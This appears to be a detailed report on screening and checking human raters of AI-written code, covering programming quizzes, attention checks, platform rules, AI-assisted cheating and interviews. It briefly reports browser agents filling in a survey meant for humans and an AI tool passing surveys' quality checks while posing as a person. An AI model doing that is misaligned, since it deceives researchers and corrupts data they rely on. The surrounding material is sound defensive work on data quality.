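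Putting the 74 back hardly changed the survey's results. For example, the share of respondents who disagreed that their workplace had a security culture fell by one percentage point. The small change is weak evidence that the 74 were genuine, though Ryan and colleagues take it as further support. The 74 made up only 7% of the enlarged sample, so their answers would have had to differ from everyone else's by 14 points to change a result by one point.

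The two groups differed on one measure. When asked about 12 common activities in their coding environment, 19% of the 74 respondents who had not passed reported none, compared with 5% of those who had passed. Those who reported none may work in less organised places, or they may have skipped the questions, which the survey allowed.

### Should an employer mind losing weak programmers?

Ryan and colleagues object that screening removes weak and hasty programmers. That is a fault in a survey of how developers handle security, because weak programmers may be the ones who most need help. They also think it unfair to discard a response that someone put effort into. An employer's quiz comes before the work, so it doesn't waste finished answers, though a good candidate who fails may lose weeks of pay.

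Screening out weak programmers mostly helps an employer who is hiring people to judge whether code is correct. Someone who can't work out what a 12-line program prints will probably struggle to find a fault in a longer one. But Ryan and colleagues didn't check whether programmers who get an output question wrong are worse at grading, and one wrong answer is weak evidence of poor skill.

Haste is harder to interpret, because a person who rushes through an unpaid survey may read carefully when the result decides whether they get a job. A retake gives people who rushed another chance without lowering the pass mark.

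Rejecting people because they don't use C-like languages is a fault in hiring as well. Lowering the pass mark is a poor remedy because it also lets in non-programmers. Retesting these people with more C-like code wouldn't help, because they need a quiz in the language they will grade.

For some projects, an employer should also seek out weak programmers. If a coding tool is meant for beginners, their opinion of which answer is easier to follow is useful. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which non-expert programmers used plain-language explanations to understand and fix AI-written code. But explanations can mislead, as incomplete comments did in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. An employer can ask beginners which answer is clearer and have raters who have passed a stricter test judge correctness.

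## Using attention checks in surveys and in code grading

A candidate who passes a knowledge quiz may still grade code without reading the whole request. Survey researchers have long used attention checks to find careless participants. The checks are easy to add, but every kind misses some careless people and wrongly flags some careful ones.

### Five kinds of check

The simplest attention check tells people which answer to choose. Ryan and colleagues put this one among the ordinary questions in their survey: "This is an attention question. Please select a little." People who click without reading will probably get it wrong. But one of these questions confused an attentive respondent, who wrote, "No idea what you are wanting from this poor question." Others may have left it blank, and the researchers counted blank answers as failures.

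Other checks hide the instruction in a longer text, a form that comes from Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko's *Instructional manipulation checks* (2009). A typical one opens with a few sentences about how hobbies affect people's decisions, then asks readers to ignore the question below, "Which of these sports do you play regularly?", and click on the title instead. This catches people who skip instructions, including careful people who see that they can answer the question without them. Prolific acknowledges in *Failed attention checks* that participants skip text that seems unnecessary and may still give good data.

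A repeated question asks for the same fact twice, for example "How many years have you worked as a programmer?" and, 20 questions later, "In what year did you get your first programming job?" People who invent their answers may contradict themselves. An honest person who took three years off may also give answers that don't match, so the employer has to allow some margin. Ryan and colleagues add that repetition bores people and can make them inattentive.

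Some attention checks ask respondents whether they agree with an impossible claim. *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020) gives the example "I was born on February 30th". This catches people who agree with everything, but also those who agree as a joke. The claim has to be impossible, because an unlikely one will be true of somebody.

An employer can set a minimum time for reading a page. Most adults take about a minute to read 300 words, so someone who leaves a page of that length after ten seconds can't have read it all, though they may already know the text from an earlier task. A careless person can still pass by leaving the page open while doing something else.

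Combining an attention check with a check for fast answers can still miss most bogus respondents. Pew Research Center found that 76% of the respondents it had identified as bogus passed both checks. In its crowdsourced sample, the two checks together removed only 7% of the bogus cases.

### What a pass or a failure shows

In one of Oppenheimer and colleagues' experiments, 213 people said how much they would pay for a soda on a hot beach. Some read that it came from a fancy resort, others from a run-down grocery store. Those who later passed a hidden-instruction check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Among the 46% who failed, the offers did not differ significantly, presumably because many had missed the few words that differed between the two versions.

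The researchers then repeated the experiment with 144 new people, putting the check first and making everyone retry until they passed. Fifty people failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second try. Once all 50 had passed, they answered the soda question much like everyone else, offering $3.23 and $2.13. So people who are careless at the start may not stay careless, and an employer can ask a rater who fails to reread the instructions before considering exclusion.

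Failure rates also vary by recruitment source. In September 2020, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues gave two attention checks to about 500 Americans from each of five sources (*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, 2021). On Prolific, 69% passed both, compared with about 46% in two MTurk samples and 22% in panels supplied by the survey companies Qualtrics and Dynata. People who passed were also more honest. When offered a small bonus for solving a puzzle that had no solution, 79% of them did not claim to have solved it, compared with 62% of those who failed.

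One of the two checks was rather strict, accepting only "strongly disagree" as a response to the statement "I currently don't pay attention to the questions I'm being asked in the survey". A fairly attentive person could honestly have chosen "disagree".

Three of the five authors worked for Prolific, which is a reason for caution. But in their second study, which used filters for data quality, participants from CloudResearch, a service that selects workers from MTurk, passed the checks more often than Prolific's did. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023), whose authors work at universities, also found more attentive participants on Prolific and CloudResearch than on MTurk, on Qualtrics or among students.

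Practised crowdworkers can do well on familiar attention checks. In 2013 and 2014, about 95% of MTurk workers with good approval records followed a hidden instruction to type "I read the instructions", compared with 39% and 26% of two groups of American students. When the hidden instruction was shorter and asked for something else, 26% of the workers and 2% of the students passed. The workers also reacted more strongly than the students did to small wording changes in a question about soda, so they weren't only better at recognising attention checks.

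More recent results from MTurk are less reassuring. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that its MTurk users did reasonably well on common checks but mostly failed a less common one. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* describes a 2025 study by Kay that used pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". In over 96% of the pairs, MTurk participants who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite, and removing those who failed standard attention checks didn't fix this. Prolific is again an interested party, but both findings are consistent with some regular workers having learned to recognize the usual checks.

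The type of check also matters. Lundmark (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding*, compared 66 experimental effects between people who passed and people who failed different checks. Passing a question about the study's content was associated with the largest increase in effects (0.08), followed by passing a blunt instruction (0.04), while passing a subtle trap made no difference. Even among people who failed, 22 of the effects were significant in the expected direction, so many of these people must have been reading at least part of the time.

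### Do checks change the other answers?

Careful people learn from an attention check that somebody is watching, and earlier experiments had found that people think harder after one. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, tested whether this affects answers to a questionnaire about behaviour at work. In two experiments with 816 MTurk workers, they found no evidence that people who saw checks answered differently from those who didn't. Shamon and Berning found that checks motivated respondents more than they put them off.

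Kung and colleagues warn that their questions were simple and concrete, and that attention checks may influence complex judgements more. Comparing two programs is more complex than reporting whether you take extra breaks. If a check makes raters look harder for errors, that is useful to an employer who wants to know which program is correct, but less desirable in a study of which answer developers like at first glance.

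### Why 36% failed one survey and 1% another

Ryan and colleagues compare their unpaid survey with one by Meem and colleagues (2024), which offered developers the chance to win a gift card. In the gift card survey, 289 of 800 people (36%) failed the single attention check. In the unpaid survey, 1.4% failed the first check and 3.2% failed the second. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the prospect of payment explains the difference.

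Payment probably explains part of the difference between the surveys, but they differed in other ways. Meem and colleagues found signs of bots and AI-written answers, whereas the unpaid survey closed in January 2022, before free chatbots existed. The unpaid survey had already turned away 52 people who said they didn't write code regularly. Both surveys recruited on social media, so an open invitation alone can't explain the difference.

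Other surveys don't follow the pattern. Reid and colleagues, in *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, told people to answer the next question with "Java" and then asked, "Based on the above text, what is your favourite programming language?" They paid everyone who completed the survey properly, yet only 24 people failed, about 5% of those whose earlier answers had been consistent. Conversely, Ryan and colleagues list a survey of GitHub and Microsoft staff, with no stated payment, that 29 of 343 people (8%) failed. So an employer that pays raters needn't expect 36% of them to fail, especially if it recruits from a platform that checks its members.

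### When a platform lets an employer refuse payment

According to Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?*, a fair check tells people explicitly what to do, is easy to read, and needs no memory or prior knowledge. It should test whether they read the question rather than the instructions above it, so the classic check that hides an instruction in that text may not qualify. Researchers may also ask whether people agree with an impossible claim, provided the answer scale has no midpoint and any degree of disagreement counts as a pass. Under that rule, Peer and colleagues could not now refuse to pay someone who chose "disagree".

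| What happened | Can the employer refuse payment on Prolific? |
|---|---|
| Failed one fair attention check | Only if the study takes less than five minutes |
| Failed two or more | Yes |
| Misunderstood the instructions | No; they get two tries, then the employer asks them to withdraw |
| Finished very fast | Only if their time is three standard deviations below the mean |
| Rushed one page | No |
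| Wrote gibberish where the task clearly asked for a paragraph | Yes |
| Scored badly on the researcher's own measure of accuracy | No |

Under the speed rule, nobody in the first study by Peer and colleagues could have been fast enough to lose their pay. Participants took 13.2 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 14.8 minutes, so the cutoff of three standard deviations below the mean was less than zero.

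Prolific's *Who should I reject?* also explains that rejections count against participants and can eventually get them removed from the platform. Like Prolific, MTurk, Upwork and Freelancer let clients reject work that doesn't meet stated criteria.

For code grading, the ban on attention checks that require prior knowledge matters most. A rater who prefers a program that can't run has made a bad mistake, but seeing that it can't run takes some knowledge of programming. An employer on Prolific should therefore assume that it has to pay this rater and can only stop giving them work. Prolific offers to review checks in advance, which would settle doubtful cases before anyone loses money.

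### Checks that make raters read the code

Passing an attention check such as "Please choose Answer A for this pair" shows that a rater read one sentence, but not that they read any code. Someone who grades 50 pairs a day will soon learn to look for such sentences. Even people who read code attentively can judge it badly, as those in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues did.

A better check looks like ordinary work but has a grade that any programmer who reads it will get right. Take the invented request "Write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The list is never empty." This answer is correct:

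```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

This one breaks off in the middle of its last line, so it can't run:

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the average of a list of numbers."""
    # Add up the numbers
    total = sum(numbers)
    # Divide by how many there are
    return total /
```

And this one works, but it is JavaScript:

```javascript
function average(numbers) {
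    return numbers.reduce((a, b) => a + b) / numbers.length;
}
```

An employer can build several checks from such material.

| Check | Expected grade | How a careful rater could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer shown twice | Tie | They assume there must be a difference and keep looking for one |
| Correct answer and JavaScript answer | The Python answer is better | They think only the method matters |
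| Correct answer and broken answer | The one that runs is better | They take the missing end for a copying error |
| An earlier pair with its answers swapped | Same program as before | The two programs are about equally good |

A check that shows raters two copies of the same program needs a "tie" option. If the form forces a choice, an employer can only look for raters who report a strong preference. This check is also the easiest for a non-programmer to pass, because a rater can see that two texts match without understanding either.

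The swapped pair catches people who always click on the left, because they will choose a different program the second time. It is weaker against random clicking, which gives a consistent result half the time when there are two choices. It also depends on the pair. If a careful rater picks the better program with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of the same choice twice is:

p² + (1 − p)²

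If a rater has probability *p* of picking the better program each time they see a pair, they will choose the same program twice about 90% of the time when the difference is clear (*p* = 0.95). For a close pair (*p* = 0.7), the figure is 58%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. An employer should therefore repeat only pairs in which one program is clearly better, and leave enough time between them for the rater to forget the first. Consistency isn't evidence of good judgement, because someone who always prefers the program with more comments will pass every time.

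Raters will recognise the average function after a few weeks, and may tell each other about it. The employer can make new checks by taking ordinary pairs of answers from the project and damaging one answer in each. A few trusted programmers should try every new check first. If they disagree about the right grade, the item tests judgement and belongs with the gold items that measure accuracy. Chatbots can also pass most of these checks, so a pass doesn't prove that a person read the answers.

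### How many failures should count

A careful rater might fail 3% of checks, roughly the higher rate in Ryan and colleagues' survey, while a person clicking at random between two answers would fail about half.

| Rule for five checks | Careful raters caught | Random clickers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 14% | 97% |
| Two failures | 0.8% | 81% |
| Three failures | under 0.1% | 50% |

Excluding workers who fail at least two of five attention checks is a sensible rule here. If each check has four choices instead of two, workers who click at random fail three quarters of the checks, and the rule excludes 98% of them. The rule is much less effective against workers who read half the pairs and guess on the rest. They fail a quarter of the two-choice checks, and the rule excludes only 37% of them.

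A rule written for a short survey that removes anyone who fails two attention checks would eventually remove almost everyone on a long project, since 81% of careful raters will have failed at least two after 100 checks. The employer should instead count failures within a recent batch. Even then, about 16% of careful raters would fail two checks in at least one of 20 batches of five. The employer should therefore respond to a bad batch with a warning and a review of the rater's recent work, and remove the rater only if it happens again.

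### Excluding people after seeing their grades

Dropping the grades of people who failed an attention check can shift the comparison between AI models, and even change which one wins. Suppose model X writes long answers and model Y writes short ones. Of 100 raters, 70 are patient and prefer X in 60% of comparisons, while 30 read quickly and prefer X in 40%. Overall, the raters choose X 54% of the time. If 20 of the quick readers fail a check at the end of a long instruction and the employer drops their grades, X's share rises to 57.5%.

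Removing those 20 corrects the result if they clicked without reading, because their grades were noise. But if they read the code and simply like short answers, the employer has distorted the result by removing a real preference. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* treats this as a question of measurement error and sets out the assumptions under which exclusion is valid.

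The timing of the checks can cause a different bias. Suppose one group of raters grades only X's long answers and another grades only Y's short ones. The first group may tire sooner and fail more checks. Removing those who fail would then leave unusually patient people in that group, so the two groups would no longer be comparable. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, suggest measuring attention before an experiment starts, with factual questions about a short passage that everyone reads. In code grading, all raters could answer the same few checks before the employer divides them into groups.

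Kung and colleagues had a related problem because only people who saw attention checks could fail them. The researchers excluded 21 people from that group in each experiment and nobody from the other group. In the first experiment, those 21 had given lower scores than everyone else. The researchers repeated the analysis with them included and got the same overall result. Any employer can run the same test on its own rankings.

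Northeastern University's *Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) advises researchers to specify in advance what counts as a low-quality response. For a grading project, that means writing down the attention checks, how many a grader may fail and which of their grades will be removed if they fail more. Setting this limit before seeing the results keeps researchers from choosing it because it favours a particular model. Someone who hasn't seen the results can then apply the rule.

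## Screening candidates who can ask an AI for the answers

The published knowledge quizzes were written when candidates cheated by using search engines or asking friends. A chatbot can explain a term, trace a short program and follow an instruction buried in a paragraph, so it can help candidates pass both quizzes and attention checks. Researchers have responded by redesigning the questions, and each redesign relied on something that chatbots did slowly or couldn't do at the time.

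### Racing the clock

In 2022, Danilova and colleagues added time limits to their quiz, which worked against people using Google. ChatGPT came out that November. Serafini and colleagues gave it the six recommended questions ten times each, without the answer choices, and it answered them correctly. They then estimated how long cheating would take by adding the time to type the question at average speed, the time ChatGPT took to reply, and five seconds to pick an answer.

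| Question | Time limit | Estimated time with typing | Without the typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 30 s | 23 s | 8 s |
| Recursive function | 30 s | 26 s | 9 s |
| Website used | 30 s | 27 s | 10 s |
| Development environments | 60 s | 23 s | 11 s |
| Value from an array | 60 s | 30 s | 8 s |
| Purpose of the prime-number code | 180 s | 60 s | 7 s |

Nobody took the quiz this way, but all six estimates fall within the time limits. The last column is closer to the time needed by someone who can copy and paste the question. The response times from 2021 showed that a limit short enough to stop pasting would also reject many programmers.

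### Questions shown as pictures

Serafini and colleagues therefore made copying harder by turning their knowledge questions into pictures, because ChatGPT could read only text at the time. For example, a candidate saw a diagram of a queue, a structure in which the first item to enter is the first to leave. After seven seconds the question appeared with five possible answers, and the candidate had 12 seconds to choose. The delay let programmers start thinking about the picture before a cheat knew what to ask.

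The researchers tested 28 questions on 121 people. They told 25 of the 51 programmers and 33 of the 70 non-programmers to use ChatGPT if possible. On the six questions the researchers later recommended, non-programmers without ChatGPT averaged 17% correct, about what blind guessing would give, while those told to use it averaged 26%. Part of that difference may come from a few people in the ChatGPT group who were possibly programmers hiding their skill.

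The claim that the set excludes 99.47% of non-programmers and keeps 94.83% of programmers, with a pass mark of five out of six, is based on these averages. Both percentages are calculated, as explained earlier, and the first has a further weakness. Most of the 33 non-programmers told to use ChatGPT soon gave up on it, and 20 used it for at most five of the 28 questions. About a quarter tried it on every question and got five right on average, when guessing would have produced about four. The result therefore describes people struggling with a text-only chatbot, and could be completely different with a better tool.

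ChatGPT didn't seem to help the programmers either. On a question about code that reverses a word, 85% of those working unaided were right, compared with 52% of those told to use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group had less experience, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a competent programmer who is used to asking an AI may do badly if they try to do so under a short time limit, so an employer should tell candidates beforehand to work alone.

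ChatGPT gained the ability to read images in September 2023, seven months before the researchers presented their paper. They expected their questions to remain effective, because taking a screenshot, uploading it and reading the reply would probably take longer than 12 seconds. The new version also mistook their queue for a stack, in which the last item to enter is the first to leave, when they left out the answer choices. But by 2026, members of the same group reported that ChatGPT could get past static picture questions.

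### From pictures to sound

In their 2026 study, Naiakshina and colleagues tried video and audio questions that reveal key information gradually. The candidate can't capture the whole question at once and has little time to pass it to an AI after it ends. In an invented example, a voice says, "I push 5 onto an empty stack, then I push 8. I pop once. Which number is on top?" A programmer knows that "pop" removes the 8, so the answer is 5. Someone who doesn't know the terms has to remember the question, type it out and wait for a reply.

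The researchers tested 74 people in three groups: programmers, non-programmers without AI, and non-programmers using ChatGPT. The programmers were highly accurate and felt little time pressure, while non-programmers struggled to find the answers in time even with ChatGPT. The researchers recommend asking six audio questions and suggest allowing 215 seconds for the set.

This is good evidence that the questions screened out people who used the version of ChatGPT available then, but the groups can't have been large. If they were about equal, each had around 25 people. Even if none of the ChatGPT users passed, their true pass rate could be as high as 12%.

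Audio questions rely on the time a candidate needs to get what they hear into a chatbot. An assistant that listens while the question plays would remove most of that delay. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test for this kind of weakness in audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The researchers tested seven of them against AI models that take in sound directly and against others that transcribe the speech for GPT-4o to answer. They also had 63 people try the puzzles, because a puzzle is useful only if people can solve it. An employer should test its audio questions on both AI models and people before each round of recruitment.

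An audio test also screens out some skilled programmers. Deaf candidates can't take it, and people who read English well may find it harder to follow by ear. A transcript would help them but would also give cheaters text to paste into an AI. So the employer has to offer and pay for an alternative, such as a supervised written test.

The University of Cologne's *Publications* page lists four papers Naiakshina co-wrote on screening questions, from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. At that pace, employers can expect any new format to last a year or two at most.

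### What free chatbots could answer in 2025

Ryan and colleagues tested how well someone with no technical knowledge could cheat. In July 2025 they searched the web for the best free chatbots and tried ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Pi. They pasted in the pseudocode from their survey and asked the questions plainly.

All five chatbots identified the function's parameter. Three worked out exactly what the program would print, and the other two came close enough for someone to pick the right answer from a list. That November, the researchers tried the other four questions recommended in 2021 on newer versions of the chatbots, which answered all four correctly.

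The only question that all five chatbots got wrong was the short Node.js program that Reid and colleagues had used on Prolific. The program prints 2727500, and the closest chatbot answer was 2727747. But the researchers got the right answer by running the program on a free website, which takes no programming skill. Asking for the result of a long calculation therefore offers little protection if candidates can copy the code.

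The experiment covered text questions only, so it confirms that the older quizzes are unsafe but can't show whether the audio questions work.

### Looking for signs of AI use

An employer might instead give candidates an ordinary test and look for traces of AI afterwards. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested this with a survey about drones and privacy. They recruited 250 Americans on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, clicks, copying and pasting.

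The researchers suspected a person of using AI if they had copied a passage from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted text at least once for every written answer, or had admitted using AI. In the five-minute survey, this applied to 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. On MTurk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that groups were working together.

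Xu and Malkin could not tell who had used AI, because some people may write their answers in another program and paste them in, while others may retype what a chatbot wrote. The Prolific figure rests on only four people out of 50. But the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance, and it gives employers another reason to avoid MTurk.

The study also looked for other differences between the suspects and the other participants. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people. Some of the differences may be due to the platforms, because 41 of the suspects came from MTurk and 145 of the others came from Prolific.

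Switching between browser tabs was a poor clue. A rule based on frequent switching agreed with the main signs for 80% of people, but Xu and Malkin's accuracy figures imply that it would have flagged 42 people, 18 of whom showed none of those signs, and missed 22 of the 46 suspects.

Speed is also hard to interpret. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written answers, 28 counted unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though that difference could be due to chance. In the paid cheating test in *Do you really code?*, non-programmers also took longer than programmers on nearly all the knowledge questions. Very fast answers may come from careless clicking and very slow ones from outside help, but a programmer may also be slow because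 of an interruption, such as a phone call.

These signals work even less well for code grading. People answering a survey about drones seldom have an innocent reason to copy a question and paste in a long answer. But a conscientious code rater copies both programs into an editor, switches windows to run them and may paste an error message into the comment box. An employer that used Xu and Malkin's rules would suspect many of its best raters and miss a cheat who photographs the screen with a phone.

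Automatic detectors of AI-written text don't solve the problem either. Ryan and colleagues had a chatbot reword its own text in a more casual style, and another chatbot classified the result as probably human-written. Only 5 of the 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues had used automatic detectors, but 17 of the 44 had rejected submissions they believed to be AI-written. An employer that rejects people on such weak evidence will turn away honest candidates and have no way of finding out how many.

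### Attention checks when software can take the survey

According to Ryan and colleagues, Westwood (2025) built an AI tool that completes whole surveys with humanlike answers, solves puzzles, and takes on the background and political views of an invented person. Velutharambath and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that AI-written answers can pass standard quality checks, so passing an attention check no longer shows that a person read the questions.

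Attention checks can still catch people who use AI for some answers and rush through the rest. Xu and Malkin's survey included a comprehension question that three leading chatbots all answered correctly when the researchers tried it. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

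Full automation is less common, but that may change. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three browser agents, AI systems that operate web pages for a user, to fill in their survey. On the standard version, Gemini refused all 30 times, Claude completed the survey 17 times and Perplexity completed it 21 times. When the survey opened with a request not to use AI, Claude refused every time and Perplexity finished 7 of 30 attempts. Both nearly always said they were AI when asked.

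Employers should add both such a request and such a question, since doing so takes almost no effort. But these agents refused partly because the survey asked for personal opinions, and an agent might be less likely to refuse questions about Python. A cheater can also choose a different agent, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Blocking copy and paste, or just asking

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting, the easiest way to use a chatbot, for 51 people on MTurk. Of these, 15 gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Seven sent no typing record, perhaps because they had tampered with the page. The researchers estimate that at least 14 may still have used AI, and one 72-word answer about dinner with the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace looked as if a chatbot had written it.

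Blocking may well have reduced AI use, but people kept from using a chatbot didn't necessarily start writing thoughtful answers. Xu and Malkin suspect blocking would work better on another platform. A more basic objection for code grading is that a rater who can't copy the code can't easily run it.

On Prolific, they asked 50 people to agree to complete the survey without AI. None showed signs of using it, compared with four of the 50 people given the ordinary version. The difference could easily be due to chance.

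Velutharambath and colleagues found that 41 of the 44 researchers who saw AI-written answers had expected them, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Two thirds of the 31 had warned participants, and about a third had blocked copying and pasting. This shows that none of the usual precautions works reliably. They may still have worked for other researchers, because anyone who kept AI out completely would not be among the 44.

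### Is a quiz still worth giving?

Ryan and colleagues conclude that screening questions exclude weak developers without excluding bots, and "should no longer be used to assess developer skill". Naiakshina and colleagues think the questions need a new format. Both groups consider the old text questions unsafe, but they disagree about whether AI tools would remain unable to answer a better question for long enough to make it useful.

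Ryan and colleagues rate timed questions as helpful against chatbots. Their stronger objection is that people can share answers. Once somebody has worked out the six audio questions, everyone they tell can pass, however well the format resists AI. An anonymous survey that pays a few pounds attracts some answer sharing, and grading work at Project Marlin's rates would surely attract more. An employer that uses audio questions therefore needs a large supply of its own, each tested on programmers and non-programmers, which makes the quiz much more expensive.

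A quiz that is easy to cheat on can still be useful if most people don't cheat. Suppose that 7% of non-programmers pass without AI and everyone who uses AI passes. If 10% of non-programmers use AI, the quiz still turns away 84% of all non-programmers. If 80% use it, the quiz turns away only 19%. In a survey about drones, the rates of suspected AI use were close to 10% on Prolific and 80% on MTurk, but people who can't program have a stronger reason to cheat on a quiz than most people have to cheat on a survey like that.

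The arguments against quizzes are strongest for anonymous surveys, where no further check follows the quiz and the answers of anyone wrongly admitted go straight into the results. An employer can follow the quiz with harder checks, so a short quiz is still worth giving to candidates from a well-run platform. It screens out people who overestimated their skill and those who can't be bothered to cheat, which saves the cost of testing them further. The employer should no longer treat a pass as proof that someone can program, and should drop the quiz if nearly everyone starts passing.

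### Watching candidates work

Fortune (2024) reported that many hiring managers had given up online interviews, at least for the final round, because of AI cheating. Deloitte had announced that it was bringing back face-to-face interviews in the UK. Raters may live on several continents, so most of their employers will have to settle for something less strict than interviewing in person.

| Method | Help it makes difficult | Help it can miss |
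|---|---|---|
| Timed test at home | Slow look-ups | Fast AI tools, shared answers |
| Screen recording | AI on the same screen | A phone, a friend in the room |
| Locked-down browser, which blocks other programs | AI on the same computer | A phone, a friend in the room |
| Video call with follow-up questions | Prepared answers | Hidden prompting, a stand-in |
| Supervised test in person | Nearly all of these | A well-hidden device |

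Xu and Malkin describe screen recording as a last resort because it invades privacy and determined cheats can still get round it. They would like crowdsourcing platforms to offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. For code grading, such a browser would need a built-in way to run programs, since candidates couldn't open their own editor.

In a supervised test, one person can watch a dozen candidates answer the same questions under the same conditions. On a call, an interviewer can assess only one candidate at a time but can ask about their reasoning. MIT's *Designing Programming Courses in the AI Era* describes this method for students, who submit code and then explain it to a teaching assistant, who might ask what happens if the input is empty. MIT notes that such sessions are expensive to run.

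An interviewer could show a candidate the two median functions from the first section and ask which is better and why. A candidate with a chatbot might have a good answer ready, so the interviewer could then ask what would happen if the caller passed a tuple, a Python sequence that can't change. Answer A would stop with an error because tuples have no `sort()`, while Answer B would still work. A candidate who understands the code can usually reason this out aloud, even if they need a hint, while one reading from a screen has to wait for each new answer and may not be able to explain it.

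Video interviews can now be cheated, although Ryan and colleagues rate them as proof against human fraud, AI and organised groups. The United Nations University warns of smart glasses that show the wearer AI-written prompts, and of teams that change a speaker's face and voice during a call so that an expert can take the interview for someone else. Such schemes take effort, but weeks of well-paid work could justify it. A second short call about grades the rater has just given would make it harder to use a stand-in only for the interview.

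Calls are affordable if they come after the other screening steps. In the earlier recruiting example, 45 of 90 candidates passed the grading test and 30 accepted the work. If each call takes half an hour of an engineer's time at £60 an hour, 45 calls cost £1,350, or £45 for each of the 30 raters who accepted. Calling all 1,110 people who answered the first survey would cost more than £33,000.

Interviews also reject some good programmers, who may freeze when a stranger watches or struggle with the interviewer's accent. The interviewer should ask everyone the same main questions, score the reasoning against a written list and let candidates type if they prefer.

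### Should raters be allowed to use AI?

Using AI is a normal part of programming, but all these measures are based on the assumption that it is cheating. In the 2024 screening study, 45 of the 51 programmers had used ChatGPT. An employer that bans all AI would make raters work in an unusual way. The ban would also be hard to enforce at home, so raters who broke it would work faster and perhaps score better than those who followed it.

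The case for a ban is strongest when the rater simply asks an AI which program is better and copies the answer. The employer could have bought that verdict itself for far less money. It also loses the benefit of asking several people. Suppose three raters each judge 80% of programs correctly and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability:

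3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three raters work independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. They would agree on every program, so Cohen's kappa would be 1, and the employer would think it had found excellent raters.

The chatbot may also share the errors of the AI system that wrote the code. If a system gets a library function's behavior wrong when writing a program, it may make the same mistake when a rater asks it to check that program. If half of its faulty programs come from mistakes it repeats in this way, a rater who relies on it will miss at least half of the faulty programs. Training the system on those grades would reward it for these mistakes.

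Velutharambath and colleagues argue that the harm from AI help depends on a study's purpose. Such help threatens research into authentic human judgement, but may matter less for factual tasks or when people and AI are meant to work together. An employer can therefore worry less about AI when graders check whether a program is correct than when they say which answer they would rather use. A chatbot can help a grader find out that a function reorders the caller's list, but it can't report the grader's own preference.

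A sensible rule distinguishes between different kinds of help:

| What the rater asks the AI to do | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Explain what a library function does | Allow, since the rater can check the documentation |
| Suggest inputs that might break the code | Allow, if the rater runs them |
| Explain the whole program | Allow only after the rater has recorded a first grade |
| Say which answer is better | Forbid |
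| Write the reasons for the grade | Forbid |

Suggested test inputs are the most useful kind of help, because raters often test too little and running the program shows what it does. An explanation of the whole program is riskier because, like the incomplete comments in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, it may make raters confident even when they are wrong.

The employer could build an approved assistant into the grading page and log what raters ask it. This also keeps confidential code out of outside chatbots. If raters record a grade before and after using the assistant, the employer can see how often they changed their grades and whether the changes were improvements. An approved assistant makes the rules clear to honest raters, though some raters will still consult a chatbot on their phone before recording their first grade.

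Candidates need to know before each test what help they may use. They should have none on a knowledge quiz, since a chatbot can answer every question. If raters will have an AI assistant on the job, it makes sense to allow the same assistant in the sample grading test. The employer should then give that test to the assistant alone and admit only candidates who do better with the assistant than it does by itself.

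## Testing candidates on sample grading work

A sample grading test measures grading ability more directly than a quiz because candidates have to do the whole job. Someone may know that `sort()` reorders a list and still not think of it when grading code with tidy comments. A quiz question about `sort()` points them to the problem, and they won't have that help when grading.

Such a test is expensive to build and takes up paid time, so it matters whether a cheap quiz would do nearly as well.

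### Do quiz scores predict grading accuracy?

No published study appears to have measured how well a programming quiz predicts people's accuracy in grading AI-written code. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026), which gave 103 people on Prolific eight multiple-choice questions about reading Python, understanding error messages and finding faults. Each person then had up to three attempts to repair one short broken program. Quiz scores correlated with success at the repair at 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

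That modest link accounts for about 14% of the variation in who succeeded. A single program is a crude measure of ability, so the quiz may predict debugging skill better than the figure suggests. But the quiz questions were much closer to debugging than a question about Booleans is. The participants also knew the program was broken and had an error message to start from, whereas a grader first has to suspect that something is wrong.

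Adriano and van der Hoek's strictest standard excluded students as well as people with imperfect quiz scores, so their fault-finding study can't isolate the effect of the quiz.

Some evidence suggests that harder tests select better workers. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) report an annotation experiment on MTurk. Workers who took a difficult qualification test were later more accurate, whether the task itself was easy or hard. On the hard task, workers who had passed a test also did better than those who held only MTurk's "Masters" qualification.

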